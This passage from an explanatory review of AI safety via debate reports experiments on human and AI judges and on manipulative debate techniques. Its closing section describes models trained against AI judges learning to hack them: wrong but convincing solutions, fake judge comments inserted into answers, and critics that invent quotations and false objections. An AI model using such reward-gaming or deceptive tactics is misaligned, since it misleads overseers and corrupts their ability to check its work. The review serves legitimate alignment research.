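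Confidence was less useful after consultancy. Average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but accuracy did not improve. Rahman and colleagues found a similar result in the COVID-19 study using the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Even after debate, judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than always saying 50%.

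Combining several people's verdicts might also help, if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, putting together people who had read about the same question. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

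These were the largest gains in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. People in one of the groups that later held discussions were already right 63.0% of the time when they answered alone after reading. That is as good as the simple majority vote and only slightly worse than the weighted one. The researchers also formed the voting groups after the experiment, so nobody knew their answer would count as a vote.

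Discussing a debate after reading it did not help participants judge the claim more accurately. Some participants talked the debate over in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Other participants discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

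### How AI judges compare

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The small models were much more accurate when the correct side's argument came first.

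The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. That describes improvement, and the larger models still gave more correct answers than people did. They probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled. The researchers also told some models to hold a particular general belief, to imitate people with right and wrong opinions. Those models started near 50% accuracy, and debate significantly improved only two of the five larger ones.

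In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged about as well as people did, with 69.8% accuracy after debates compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when both it and the debaters knew the background and beliefs of the study's participants. It agreed with the human judges on only about two thirds of the claims, so it did not imitate them closely.

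## Can a debater win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses?

In the experiments so far, the debaters were either people with at most a few months' practice or AI models not trained to beat the judges. Training debaters on a judge's verdicts would be a much harder test of that judge, because the debaters would learn to repeat any argument that wins. Judge hacking can therefore start from a weakness that barely affects the judge's average accuracy.

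Suppose a judge is right in 95 of 100 debates, and all five mistakes happen when the liar cites an invented statistic, a trick that nearly always works on this judge. Untrained liars rarely try it, but a trained liar might do it every time, and the same judge would then be wrong in most debates. If the five mistakes had nothing in common, the liar could learn nothing from them. So the danger depends on whether people make systematic errors and whether an honest opponent can stop a liar from exploiting them.

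### Debates rewritten to mislead

Liu and colleagues tested four possible weaknesses with AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side described the facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's. An AI model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques. It did this for each side in turn, so the techniques supported the true answer as often as the false one. The researchers made two versions of each manipulated debate, for a total of 64, and also kept the four originals.

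The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific and excluded 31, nearly all for reading too fast. Each of the other 369 did a practice round and then read one debate, without seeing the story. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the side accusing the real culprit.

Liu and colleagues report that, on average, a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a technique and 49.7% when the other side did, and the reported effect is half of this gap.

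| Technique | What the rewritten side did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made one early interpretation the reference point and kept returning to it | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
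| Extra length | Added a second reason, with more facts and explanation | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. Only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each one, so we can't tell from the study which works best, or whether any particular one works.

People rarely recognized the manipulation. After the verdict, the researchers asked whether either side had argued in a biased way. About 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate had noticed some bias, but so had 49% of those who had read an original. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique as well. Those who identified the side had chosen it in their verdict 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others (p = 0.014).

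Identifying the manipulated side may have protected judges from it, but people may also be readier to call a side biased once they have decided against it. Judges who identified that side were no more accurate (52% against 51%), because it was telling the truth about half the time. People who said they were familiar with the technique followed it just as often as those who were not.

### How much the experiment shows

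Judges were right in 190 of the 369 debates, or 51.5%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was about the same on the original debates (37 of 72, or 51.4%), so manipulation was not the cause. The techniques left the overall figure unchanged because they helped each side equally often. The published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used a technique and about 43% of the time when the lying side did.

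The low accuracy also limits how far the result applies to other debates. Judges who can't tell from the evidence who is guilty have little except style to judge by. Techniques like these might matter less where judges can rely on verified quotations, as in the hidden-text setting.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation, because the researchers kept the opponent's turns exactly as they were in the original debate. In a real debate, the opponent could point out a false choice or put the jargon into plain words. The experiment therefore left out the main safeguard that debate is supposed to provide. The researchers also never let both sides use a technique, although in training both debaters would learn whatever works. If a technique helps honest and dishonest debaters equally, its effects might largely cancel out.

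In the extra-length condition, the longer side also gave an additional reason backed by additional facts, and a judge who gives weight to more evidence isn't necessarily making a mistake. This condition had the largest estimated effect, so some of the overall shift may have been reasonable.

Before showing people the manipulated debates, the researchers also had six AI models judge each one. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. Without this filter, the debates would probably have moved people by less than 8.6 points. But training a debater can involve trying many thousands of arguments and keeping those that win, which is a much stronger filter, so a trained debater may move people by more than 8.6 points.

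These debaters used the techniques because the researchers told them to. The study shows that people are susceptible to the techniques, but it can't show that debaters would discover them in training or prefer them to honest argument. In the reading experiments, Khan and colleagues had found that judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, so the pressure to win doesn't always favour the dishonest debater.

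The study's apparent effect of speaking order may instead reflect differences in difficulty between the stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an effect of order. But the truthful side always spoke first in debates about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% for the first two stories, and 29% and 51% for the other two. Separating order from difficulty would require both orders for each story, which is how Carro and colleagues arranged their debates.

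Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, where the thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet. In that story, judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases (85%), and the others in 4 of 16 (25%). In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence were right less often than the rest (63% against 76%). Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help when the decisive clue is physical, but nobody has tested this.

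### Could better rules or a jury protect the judge?

The theoretical worry doesn't depend on these four techniques. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They call for solutions, such as diverse juries, according to Carro and colleagues. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, also lists systematic human error among its open problems.

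The AI Security Institute has proposed debate rules that would partly fix this problem. Suppose people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim by breaking it into smaller questions for the judge, and the opponent may overrule the judge's answers on up to 1% of questions. With ideal debaters, a claim wins only if some argument for it would hold up no matter which 1% of answers were wrong.

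It is hard to decide which questions the 1% should be a share of. If it is a share of the questions people normally face, trained debaters could still steer the debate towards the 1% that people get wrong. Researchers could instead use the questions that trained debaters ask, but they would still have to find out how often people get those wrong.

A reader of the proposal also objected that the answers that matter to a particular claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so the opponent could overrule every one of them and defeat even a true claim. The reader's second objection was that nobody can measure the error rate directly on questions without known answers. A reply to this second objection suggested giving some of the questions to larger and more expert teams with more time. As a practical alternative, it suggested raising the allowance until debates stop producing useful answers,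 then lowering it slightly. This sets the allowance by what the method can tolerate, which may be less than the number of mistakes people really make.

A jury can be more accurate than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 21.6% of the time. If all three fall for the same arguments, the vote is wrong 30% of the time. A larger jury therefore gives little protection against a weakness that everyone shares, but a more varied jury might force a dishonest debater to find an argument that works on several kinds of people.

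Carro and colleagues found some evidence that discussion helps panels of AI judges when the judges are varied. Each panel included some judges told to hold correct general beliefs and some told to hold wrong ones. In panels of seven drawn from different models and given different personas, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Judges in the uniform panels tended to give in to the majority, and those with the correct answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

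In the same team's experiments, people voted more accurately after debate, but the researchers did not compare diverse groups with groups of similar people. None of the debaters tried to exploit the jury either, so the experiments don't test the protection that Voudouris and colleagues have in mind.

### What happens when AI models train against AI judges

Several experiments in 2026 trained models on a judge's verdicts and measured what the models learned. All of the judges were AI models, so the experiments show how judge hacking can develop, but not how quickly it would develop against people.

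In the simplest version of this problem, a model tries to convince the judge without an opponent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge accepted the solution. The judge never saw the correct answer and stayed the same throughout training. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 27% of wrong solutions at the start and 86% later on, while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. Some wrong solutions were fluent and almost right. For example, the strongest judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

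Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end, though even the strongest came to accept about half of them. Zhou (2026) found a similar problem in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. When a model trains on its own verdicts, those verdicts do not reliably show whether an answer is correct.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent helps. They trained a model on harder mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 30% of the way through training, it did this in roughly 90% of cases.

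The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been at the start. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because developers can't tell when to stop training before accuracy falls if nobody knows the right answers.

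This success depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions.

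Even with a word limit, the critic easily misled a deliberately weakened judge by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

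Telling the truth persuasively was also hard to learn. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly. The same model quickly learned to recognise correct solutions when that was its only task, so it could identify which solutions were right well before it could convince the judge.

People would probably not fall for a solution that pretends to be the judge, but they may share the weakness for length, as the April 2022 reading experiment suggested. Kenton and colleagues also cite work outside debate by Wen and colleagues, which showed that training on human ratings can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. No opponent challenged those answers, so the finding doesn't show how much an honest debater would help.
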